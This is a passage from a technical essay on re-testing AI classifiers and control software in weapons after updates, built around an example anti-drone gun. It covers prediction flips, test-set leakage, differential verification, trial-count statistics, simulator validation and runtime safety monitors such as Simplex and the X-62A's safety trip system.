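The most common remedy is distillation, in which developers train the new model both to give the right answers and to imitate the old model's scores. Plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues reduced that problem by giving six times as much weight to images the old model had got right. When they retrained the same classifier, this cut the flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the overall error rate rose from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. The method helped much less when they added new categories, as developers would have to do for a gun that must recognise new types of drone. When the number of categories doubled, their best version cut flips only from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent.

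Averaging the scores of many separately trained models evens out their random differences. With 16 models averaged before the update and 16 after, the flip rate fell to 1.7 per cent. But the gun's computer would have to run all 16, and a slower classifier could create timing problems elsewhere.

Ricci and colleagues had more success with new categories. During training, they added a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, which forced the model to build wider margins for the old ones, and then removed the bonus when the model went into use. They also trained the model to imitate both the old classifier and a newly trained one. Flips fell from 14.0 to 9.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and from 9.2 to 6.0 per cent on the larger ImageNet. The version with the fewest flips on ImageNet made more errors overall than an untreated model (34.1 against 32.9 per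 cent), but another version had almost as few flips without the increase in errors.

Developers can also train the model to keep its flip rate within a set limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) includes this in an overview of several approaches, but its own method lets a model decline to answer while limiting how many correct answers it gives up by doing so. For the gun, declining would mean holding fire. That would protect helicopters, but holding fire too often would leave the base undefended.

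Eliminating flips altogether may leave almost no room for improvement. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues at the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to repair a classifier of car images by adjusting a small number of its parameters. They had 10,186 images and tried 66 combinations of settings, ten times each. For cars seen from the front or back, they found a repair that broke nothing in the test data, but the gain was small. For partly hidden cars, they could not avoid breaking some cases. When they allowed no flips in either the training or the test data, the number of repairs fell to very few, such as one or none.

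The Fujitsu team also noticed that their method tended to repair the easiest cases, because it gave every repair equal weight. A gun's developers should give more weight to repairs involving civil aircraft and friendly drones, or training may mainly correct errors involving birds.

Another approach is to keep the old model on board and use it where the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model. In the three examples they reported, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, compared with always using the new model. It is hard to identify the risky cases. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted flips well if the researchers already knew that the old model was right, but only slightly better than guessing if they did not. A gun in service would not have that information. None of these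 methods removes the need for a re-test, although they can leave testers with fewer flips to examine.

### Building the test set

A test set for the gun needs fixed safety cases that testers repeat after every update. These include every known near miss, every dangerous error that an earlier update corrected, and difficult examples of each object the gun must not shoot. Because the scenes stay the same, testers can see which version introduced an error. Nobody should remove a case because the new version fails it. If a case's label is wrong, somebody outside the development team should correct it and rerun the old and new versions.

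Fixed cases gradually become less like the gun's real surroundings, so testers also need fresh scenes, recorded after the developers finished collecting their training data. Ideally, these come from where the gun is operating, in the current season and with the current sensors. Two people should label each scene without seeing the classifier's answer, since a labeller who sees "drone" on the screen may be inclined to agree. Testers should run both versions on the fresh scenes, as with any addition to the tests.

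Some fixed and fresh scenes should remain hidden from the developers. As the Pentagon's test manual recommends, testers outside the development team should hold them. These testers can report that the classifier made 35 errors on civil aircraft without handing over the images. Developers will reasonably object that they can't correct errors they can't see. The testers can release some of the images, but must then replace them with new hidden ones.

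Testers should report results separately for each important group. The groups should follow from the safety functions, so for the gun they should include at least civil helicopters, light aircraft, airliners and several types of friendly drone. Testers should also check these groups under different combinations of conditions, because a classifier might handle helicopters well and darkness well but fail on helicopters in the dark. Testing every combination would require an enormous number of scenes, so the team should choose the combinations that are both plausible and dangerous. How many scenes each group needs depends on how rare an error the testers must be able to detect.

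The team should choose the groups and the pass marks before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wants the update released can merge helicopters with airliners until the loss disappears. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5 per cent threshold, about one would look different by chance even if the update had changed nothing important. When a safety group looks different, the sensible response is to test it again with new scenes, because a false alarm does far less harm than losing a helicopter.

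A good report would therefore show the fixes, negative flips and total errors for each group, and distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Mistaking a helicopter for a hostile drone could kill its crew, whereas the gun would hold fire if the model mistook it for a friendly drone.

### How a test set goes stale or leaks

A test set goes out of date when conditions change after its scenes were recorded. Suppose the gun's team recorded all its scenes in January. By June the trees have leaves, a rescue service has bought a new type of helicopter, and the enemy flies a smaller drone. The new version may still score 96 per cent on the January scenes but only 88 per cent on scenes from June.

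The team can detect this problem by testing the old version on both sets of scenes, because that version has not changed. If it scored 95 per cent on the January scenes and scores 87 per cent on the June ones, the surroundings have become harder for it, and the January results no longer describe the gun's performance in service. The team should judge overall performance on the newer scenes but keep the old safety cases, because January's conditions will return.

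A leak occurs when information about the test set reaches the training process. The crudest leak is training on the test images. A less obvious one is filming a helicopter for a minute and dividing the frames at random between training and testing. At 30 frames per second, that makes 1,800 nearly identical images, and the classifier can do well on the test frames by recognising the same helicopter against the same cloud. All the frames from one flight should go into the same set.

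Choosing among versions by their test scores can make the final result look too good, even if no developer ever opens a test image. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each of which would make 35 errors on average in 1,000 scenes of civil aircraft. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 would make only about 24 by luck. The developers choose that version and report 24 errors, but on new scenes it would make about 35. Developers should use one set of scenes to choose among versions, and testers should use another for the final result.

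Test scenes also leak through corrections, because a failed scene that testers send back to the developers is likely to end up in the next training set. If the retrained model then passes, testers learn that the developers corrected the error in that scene, but much less about how the model handles similar helicopters. The team should record who has seen each scene and search the training data for near-copies before every re-test. It should also limit how often developers can ask for results on the hidden scenes, because they can adjust the model to each result.

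### Proving how far two versions can disagree

Every test set leaves some inputs untested. Differential verification can cover some of these by proving a limit on how much the outputs of two networks can differ for any input in a defined region. The region might be all the images that can result from making each pixel of one photograph up to 2 per cent lighter or darker, which are too many to test individually.

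Calculating the range of possible outputs for each network separately and then subtracting one range from the other gives very loose limits on how much the outputs can differ, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose a single neuron multiplies its input by 2.0 in the old network and 2.1 in the new one, and the input can be anything from 0 to 10. The old output lies between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 21, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of up to 21. The real difference is 0.1 times the input, so it is never more than 1.

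*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a better method, which pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and follows the difference through both networks together. If the layers have weights W₁ and W₂ and receive inputs x₁ and x₂, the difference between their results, leaving out constant terms, is

W₁x₁ − W₂x₂ = W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂

The first part carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights in the current layer. If retraining changed the weights only a little, both parts stay small. In an example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), calculating the ranges separately gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference, while tracking the difference directly narrows it to −3.11 to 2.56.

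Most of these networks also replace negative values with zero at each neuron. If the verifier can't determine whether a value will be negative, it uses a range wide enough to cover both possibilities. The resulting limit always holds but may be too loose to be useful. The verifier can then divide the region in half and check each half separately, which takes more time.

Proving that two classifiers always choose the same label is harder. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that this problem belongs to a class for which every known exact method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. They also found that tracking the differences between the two networks does not help. A retrained network is also bound to disagree with the old one somewhere, so the proof would normally fail over any large region of inputs.

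They therefore proposed a weaker guarantee, that the new network chooses the same label whenever the old one's confidence is above a set level, such as 99 per cent. On networks that classify particles for the CERN physics laboratory, their tool proved 77 such guarantees, while a leading general-purpose verifier proved 18. In a weapon, this guarantee would also carry over the old network's confident errors. If the old classifier was more than 99 per cent sure that a helicopter was a drone, the new one would make the same mistake.

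*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement differently. It proves that the outputs of two networks stay close for at least a certain share of the inputs in a region, so a few exceptions no longer make the proof fail. The guarantee can still be very cautious. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, it guarantees closeness for only 23.6 per cent of inputs, although a direct calculation from the same limits gives at least 77 per cent. The share also refers to artificial variations around an input, such as random changes to its pixels, not to the scenes a gun will encounter.

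The networks in these studies are small. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks each have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The smallest classifier in the experiments by Yan and colleagues has about 12 million parameters, roughly 900 times as many. Besides ACAS Xu, *SimCert* uses handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use similar test cases, plus traffic signs, for the related problem of comparing two inputs to one network. A video frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 300 times as many pixels as a picture of 32 by 32.

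Differential verification is therefore most promising for a small network that works with a few measurements, such as an object's speed, height and radar echo. It suits updates that are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, as when engineers compress a tested network to fit a smaller processor. If the gun's classifier were small enough, the team could also try to prove that retraining had not changed the label for any input close to one of its fixed safety cases. But no one can write down a region that contains every possible image of a helicopter, so the team would still need fresh recordings of real helicopters even if the proof succeeded.

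## How many trials are enough

The example gun is allowed to select at most 1 in 1,000 friendly drones. Suppose testers fly a friendly drone past the updated gun 100 times, and the gun ignores it every time. A gun that selects 1 friendly drone in 100, ten times the limit, would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100 trials. Testers therefore have to work out how many successes in a row would be good evidence that the gun meets the limit.

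### What a run without failures proves

If a weapon fails each trial with probability p, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers choose n so that a weapon exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the gun needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lists the rounded figures of 3,000 and 30,000.

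| Trials without a failure | Failure rate shown, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below 45% |
| 60 | Below 4.9% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Below 0.01% |

The operational test of Patriot build 8 had five targets, and the example gun's full set includes 60 live tests. At two hours each, 2,995 live trials would take almost 6,000 hours, or about 750 eight-hour days on a range.

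A good weapon can also fail this test. A gun that selects 1 friendly drone in 2,000, half the limit, would complete 2,995 trials without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would pass only 74 per cent of the time. Testers can allow one failure if they raise the number of trials to 4,742, but they have to decide that beforehand, because extending the test only after a failure would give a bad weapon a second chance to pass.

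### Independent and representative trials

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) compares testing to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an input, and the mix of balls matches the mix of inputs the software will receive in service. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* states that, for a reliability claim based on such testing to hold, testers must choose each case with the probability it has in real use and recognise every failure.

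Trials are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Suppose the testers get their 3,000 trials from 30 flights, with 100 passes in each. If the light, the drone and its route hardly change during a flight, the gun may handle all 100 passes alike. The testers then effectively have 30 trials, which show only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent. Even with a weaker correlation of 0.1 between passes on the same flight, a standard correction reduces the 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones (3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1)). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds cases in which more failure-free testing adds no confidence, because every input so far may have been easy.

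Representative trials have the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose 1 in 100 real encounters happens in fog, where the gun selects 1 friendly drone in 10. Errors in fog alone then use up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000. Testers who fly only in clear weather could complete 300,000 trials without discovering the problem with fog.

Live firing, simulation and recorded data each have a different weakness. Live trials use the real weapon, but they are few and limited to a handful of ranges, and safety rules exclude some of the most dangerous situations. Simulated trials are plentiful, but every run shares the simulator's mistakes, so 30,000 runs can all repeat the same wrong assumption. Recordings contain real aircraft and sensor noise, but they cannot respond to the weapon. If the new software would have pointed the camera somewhere else, the recording does not show what the camera would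 have seen.

Some engineers reject the whole calculation for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that most programs do not have the same chance of failure on every run. One of their examples is a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails the next time. They add that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence of what one copy will do in its second hour. No number of short trials from a fresh start would have revealed the Patriot clock error, for example. Their objection is strongest for conventional software, where engineers can often look for such faults directly. It is weaker for a learned component that processes varied scenes, because a failure rate over those scenes is meaningful if testers sample them properly.

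### Showing that an update made nothing worse

Showing that a change has not degraded a safety function, as section 3 requires, usually means comparing two failure rates. The usual settings are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (two-sided), and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test. The number of trials for each version is then about

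n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent, this gives about 2,300 trials per version, or 4,600 in all. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it gives about 23,500 per version, because failures are so rare that even doubling the rate produces few extra failures.

A small comparison will therefore usually find "no significant difference", whether or not there is one. With 300 trials per version, testers would detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent less than a fifth of the time. A non-inferiority test is better because it requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If both versions really fail 1 per cent of the time, ruling out an increase of one percentage point takes about 1,550 trials per version. That figure assumes the same power and a 2.5 per cent chance of passing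 a version that is worse by exactly that margin.

Testers can often save trials by running both versions of the software on the same recorded scenes, or on simulated missions with the same random events, and applying McNemar's test to the cases where the results differ. How many trials they save depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap.

| What the update did | Cases needed, each run on both versions |
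|---|---|
| Kept every old failure and added as many new ones | About 790 |
| Fixed half of the old failures but broke 1.5% of all cases | About 1,570 |
| Produced failures unrelated to the old ones | About 2,320 |

A small code change is likely to resemble the top row. A model retrained from scratch may be closer to the bottom row, where pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Live trials are hard to pair because the wind changes between them and a drone that has been shot down can't be used again.

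### Stopping early

Testers who see ten failures in the first fifty trials should not have to run the other 2,250. But *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control programs, warns that checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces too many false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks, each at the usual 5 per cent threshold, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14 per cent.

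A sequential test allows for the repeated checks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one during the Second World War. Suppose the old version fails 1 per cent of the time, and testers want to know whether the new one fails 2 per cent of the time. After each trial, they update a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how many times more likely the results so far are at a 2 per cent failure rate than at 1 per cent. A failure doubles the ratio, because it is twice as likely at the higher rate. A success multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, which is slightly less than 1.

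To limit both kinds of error to about 5 per cent, the testers reject the new version if the ratio reaches 19 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19. They reject it if the first five trials all fail and accept it if the first 291 all succeed. On average, the test takes about 850 trials if the failure rate is still 1 per cent and about 680 if it has doubled. A test of fixed length with the same error limits takes about 1,550.

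Newer methods compare two versions when neither failure rate is known in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for robot tasks scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended the idea to partial success and reported cutting the number of simulated runs by 25 to 35 per cent, or roughly 500 to 700.

A sequential test can run longer than a fixed-length one, so testers should set a maximum number of trials beforehand. Stopping early can also leave rare conditions almost untested. If 1 trial in 100 takes place in fog, a test that ends after 291 successes will include only about three trials in fog. A sensible plan therefore sets a minimum number of trials for each dangerous condition, whatever the overall result.

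### Counting the old version's trials

IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Daniels and Tudor similarly say that a test must restart after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it is reasonable to call the standard's rule too strict. They concede that small changes can ruin reliability but say this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though less so than before.

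The simplest compromise is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version completed 3,000 trials without a failure, and the testers need 2,995 such trials to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they credit half of the old trials, they need 1,495 new ones. If they credit a quarter, they need 2,245, and if they credit all of them, they need none. The answer depends almost entirely on the fraction the testers choose. If the old trials were in fact irrelevant, 1,495 new trials without a failure would give only 78 per cent confidence.

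Researchers including Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and Peter Bishop have tried to replace that choice with assumptions an assessor can defend. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as results come in, but nobody can justify such a detailed starting point. Their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a few statements from the assessor, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". It then takes the most pessimistic answer consistent with them.

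With that statement alone, an assessor would need 1,731 failure-free trials of the new version to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is far fewer than 2,995 because the assessor started out 80 per cent confident. Evidence from the old version can reduce the number further. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) analyses what it calls unconditional improvement, which requires the assessor to be confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good or bad the old one really is. If that confidence is 90 per cent and the old version has a very long record without failures, the paper's formula reduces the number of trials from 1,731 to 830.

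Few updates justify such a claim. Adding an independent monitor that can only stop the gun from firing is a good candidate, at least for wrong engagements, because the updated gun should fail only where the old one also failed. A simple bug fix is a less certain candidate, since fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. A retrained classifier is a poor candidate, because retraining usually causes some negative flips. An update to improve performance may not be meant to improve safety.

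If the assessor knows only that systems built by the new method are usually safer than systems built by the old one, a very long failure-free record for the old system can lower confidence in the new one. The record shows that this particular old system was exceptionally good, which makes it more likely that the new one is worse. In one example from the research, confidence in the new version began to fall after about 500 million successful uses of the old one.

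Relying on the most pessimistic estimate can also require more testing than ignoring the old version. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the assessor was 90 per cent sure that the new version was an improvement. In that case, 100,000 failure-free runs supported an expected failure rate of 1 in 8,800. The simple formula, which ignores the old version, needs only 40,394 failure-free runs to show the same rate at 99 per cent confidence, although the two claims are not quite equivalent because the first concerns an average and the second an upper limit. When the assessor was certain of an improvement, 100,000 runs supported an expected rate of 1 in 38,000, for which the simple formula would have needed about 175,000.

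Littlewood and colleagues show that, even with that certainty, it is too optimistic to assume the new version has the same range of likely failure rates as the old one. In their example, this seemingly cautious assumption gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 12,100 after 10,000 failure-free runs, but the most pessimistic answer is 1 in 7,200. This is because an improvement might have turned a version that fails one time in ten, which tests would quickly expose, into one that fails one time in 5,000, which can survive thousands of tests.

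The same paper shows that there may be a floor below which testing cannot push the new version's expected failure rate. If the assessor knows only that the old version's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, no number of successful trials can bring the new version's expected rate below 1 in 1,000. The floor disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old version had no relevant fault. Such confidence is plausible for a short routine that stops the gun, but not for a classifier.

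Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask only for safety over a limited future period, which is easier to prove. If an assessor is initially 50 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous fault, 1,000 uses without an accident support 95 per cent confidence that the next 200 will also be accident-free. If the initial confidence is 92 per cent, the same record supports 95 per cent confidence in the next 5,000 uses. This approach would suit a limited release of simple safety code.

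The most recent result suggests that old evidence deserves less credit than people might expect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. Even though the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

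All these results depend on the starting statements, which assessors have little experience of quantifying. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which an assessor had put a number on their confidence in an improvement. Logs that record failures but not their type can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. For the gun, a log that notes only "wrong decision" does not distinguish firing at a friendly drone from ignoring a hostile one.

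A programme that counts trials of earlier versions should therefore report the result with and without them, and state how much weight they must be given for the new version to pass. If it passes only when the old trials count in full, a reviewer will know to check whether those trials still apply to the new software.

### Errors over many updates

A test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of degraded versions may be acceptable for a single update. But if developers submit 20 degraded versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This case is pessimistic, because most updates should not be degraded. If only five of the 20 are degraded, the chance is about 23 per cent. Submitting the same degraded version repeatedly also raises the chance that it passes, so a failed version should not be retested until the developers have changed something relevant.

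One remedy is an error budget. To keep the total risk over 20 updates below 5 per cent, testers can allow each update a 0.25 per cent chance of passing wrongly. The gun would then need 5,989 failure-free trials per update instead of 2,995. Doubling the trials cuts each update's chance of passing wrongly by a factor of twenty, which is worthwhile in simulation but hardly affordable on a range.

Small permitted losses can also add up from one update to the next, which researchers in medicine call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a developer whose updates gradually made the software worse. Each update lowered one of two measures of accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next did the reverse, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.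 Each update was within the permitted margin of 5 points, so a policy of comparing it with the last approved version let both measures decline steadily.

Feng and colleagues prevented most of this by requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version, and by setting one error budget across a moving window of 15 updates. Old tests eventually stopped counting against the budget, so the developer could keep submitting new versions. A policy that compared updates only with the original approved nearly everything when the simulated updates first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, because the original had become too low a standard.

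These guarantees assume conditions stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error control fails when the data change over time, and an adaptive enemy will change them deliberately.

### Checking a simulation against live trials

Since only simulation can supply thousands of trials of a whole weapon, a re-test often depends on whether the simulator is accurate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out how to check a simulator for operational testing. Before the test, the team chooses what to compare, such as the time a gun takes to stop firing, and over what range of conditions. It then runs live and simulated trials under matching conditions. The team must not validate a simulation with data that was used to build it. The military's operational testers then decide whether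 to accredit the simulation, that is, approve it for one particular use.

The manual also requires the team to justify the number of live trials, for example with a power analysis. If the simulator predicts that the gun destroys 90 per cent of drones but the real figure is 80 per cent, testers need about 85 live engagements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Measurements such as stop times give more information than hits and misses. If stop times typically vary by 0.02 seconds, about 32 live measurements would usually be enough to detect a simulator error of 0.01 seconds.

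Checking the parts of a simulation separately is not enough. In older guidance, DOT&E put more weight on whether the whole simulation represents the real system for its intended use than on whether testers have validated every component. A good radar model and a good drone model could still produce wrong results together, for example if one of them omits ground reflections.

Good agreement between a simulator and a few live trials reveals little about rare failures. Suppose the gun completes 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure, and the simulator correctly predicts the result of all 60 live ones. The simulated runs show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 inside the simulator. But the 60 correct predictions show only that the simulator misses a real failure in less than 4.9 per cent of encounters. The real failure rate could therefore still be almost 5 per cent, the same limit the 60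 live trials would have given without the simulator.

Any further credit has to come from knowledge of how the weapon and the simulator work. Under the manual, testers may extend live results to untested conditions using physical laws or other well-established knowledge, as long as they estimate the uncertainty, but a lack of live data may rule out accreditation for some conditions. More simulated runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not a constant error in the simulator.

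How much simulated runs should count therefore depends on the safety function being tested. A simulator needs little more than correct positions, angles and timing to test whether the gun stays inside its marked sector, so thousands of runs on the gun's real computer can provide most of the evidence. To test whether the classifier recognises a friendly drone in fog, the simulator has to reproduce how fog looks to the camera, and live flights and fresh recordings should count for much more. An update can also make a previously suitable simulator unsuitable. If the new classifier relies on heat from a drone's motors and the simulator gives every motor the same temperature, the simulator's earlier accreditation no longer covers tests of that classifier.

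## Separate safety limits that an update does not touch

Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon leaves its marked area in fewer than 1 in 100,000 missions, and the next update could put all that evidence in doubt. A safety monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. It is a separate, simpler program or circuit that overrides the main software when the weapon is about to break a limit.

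In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on these designs, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) state that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. That is fair for the monitor's own logic, but a monitor also depends on sensors, processor time and assumptions about how the weapon moves, and an update to the main software can change any of these.

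### How a monitor stops a breach

Suppose a loitering munition must stay inside a marked area. It flies at 50 metres per second, and its safe action is a steady turn at a 45-degree bank. The monitor repeats four steps many times a second.

1. It predicts how far the weapon would still travel towards the boundary if the turn began now. The turn has a radius of about 255 metres (50² ÷ 9.81). Half a second to react and roll into the turn adds 25 metres, and possible error in the measured position adds 20, for a total of 300 metres.
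2. It compares that figure with the actual distance to the boundary.
3. If the boundary is 300 metres away or less, it disconnects the main software's steering commands and switches to a simple backup program.
4. The backup program recovers the weapon by breaking off any attack and turning back into the area.

The monitor has to act early because a weapon can be still inside its limits but already unable to stay within them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

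After the recovery, the monitor can return control to the main software or wait for a person to release it. Returning control immediately risks rapid switching at the boundary. Waiting is probably better for a weapon, because the main software was just about to break a limit.

F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014 to keep them from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It relied on the aircraft's flight path, regardless of who or what was flying, so the same design suits an AI pilot that changes often.

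The F-16 system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Commanders would be tempted to turn off a monitor that kept stopping legitimate attacks, so testers need to measure false alarms as well as missed breaches.

### From Simplex to a published standard

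This design comes from the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller and a simple, thoroughly checked one run side by side, and a decision module chooses which one steers. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the architecture to work by Seto and others in 1998 and by Sha in 2001. Sha described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 airliner has a similar arrangement. Its secondary controller follows the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within that simpler design's limits.

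The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into a standard for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It is a civil standard, so a weapons programme would have to choose to adopt it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. It also separates the limit from an earlier trigger threshold. For the munition, the limit is the edge of the area and the threshold lies 300 metres inside it. Crossing the threshold starts a recovery, and crossing the limit means the safety system has failed.

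The designer also has to work out the system's coverage, which is the full set of conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and the recovery function can still fix it. A weapon's final attack leaves a serious gap in that coverage. If the munition dives at 100 metres per second and needs 1.5 seconds to pull away, it can't recover in the last 150 metres. The standard allows an aircraft to use the system only within its coverage, and a diving weapon can't meet that condition all the way to impact. The monitor therefore has to check the area, the time and the operator's consent before the weapon passes the last point where it can pull away.

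Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a monitor's components need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a failure of the steering software could kill someone, engineers must check the monitor as strictly as they would have to check that software without a monitor. The monitor is easier to check only because it is small, so a proof about its operating states may be practical even when a proof about the whole weapon is not. ASTM says its 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex software after certification with minimal changes to the approval, but it tells designers not to use a monitor to excuse poor design.

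### Interlocks and partitions

A hardware interlock physically prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues cite a lift that cannot move while its doors are open. On the example gun, the steel block that keeps the barrel away from the flight path is an interlock, and no software update can remove it. Engineers could add an electrical contact that completes the firing circuit only while the operator holds down a switch.

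The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided in an earlier model. Because of faults in the software, the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The earlier model had some of the same faulty code, but its interlocks had prevented the harm.

An interlock protects only against the condition its designers chose. The contact in the firing circuit stops the gun from firing without the operator's consent, but if an update leaves the software's fire command permanently on, the gun will shoot as soon as the operator presses the switch. The contact must also have its own wiring, because an update can defeat it if the main computer opens and closes it.

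When the monitor is a program, partitioning keeps the main software from interfering with it. Memory partitioning gives each program its own memory and blocks the others from writing there. Time partitioning reserves part of the processor's time for each program. In the earlier example, sorting a long list of drones could delay the gun's response to the stop button by 0.2 seconds. If the operating system reserved 5 milliseconds in every 20 for the monitor, a stop order would wait at most about 20 milliseconds, however long the list was.

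Both kinds of partition depend on the operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor leaves the machine unprotected. Putting the monitor on its own processor with its own power supply removes that weakness but adds weight and parts. That seems acceptable for the gun, but engineers working on a cheap drone may have to accept partitions and re-test them whenever the operating system changes.

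### Changing AI pilots on the X-62A

The best-known example of rapid software changes within separate safety limits is the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and fly under software control. Developers first flew AI pilots on it in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) counted 21 test flights by September 2023, when the aircraft also flew against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, which averages to more than 4,700 lines per flight.

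Defense News (2024) reported that developers sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting the team update an AI pilot and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Safety pilots were also on board, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over. If all 21 flights had been comparable, that record would show only that the AI pilots needed a safety pilot to take over on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The flights were not really comparable, because the software kept changing.

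Test flights also have protections that a weapon in combat lacks. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test of a monitored neural network, lists protections such as flying only in clear weather and between set altitudes, planning every scenario, and trying each one in simulation first.

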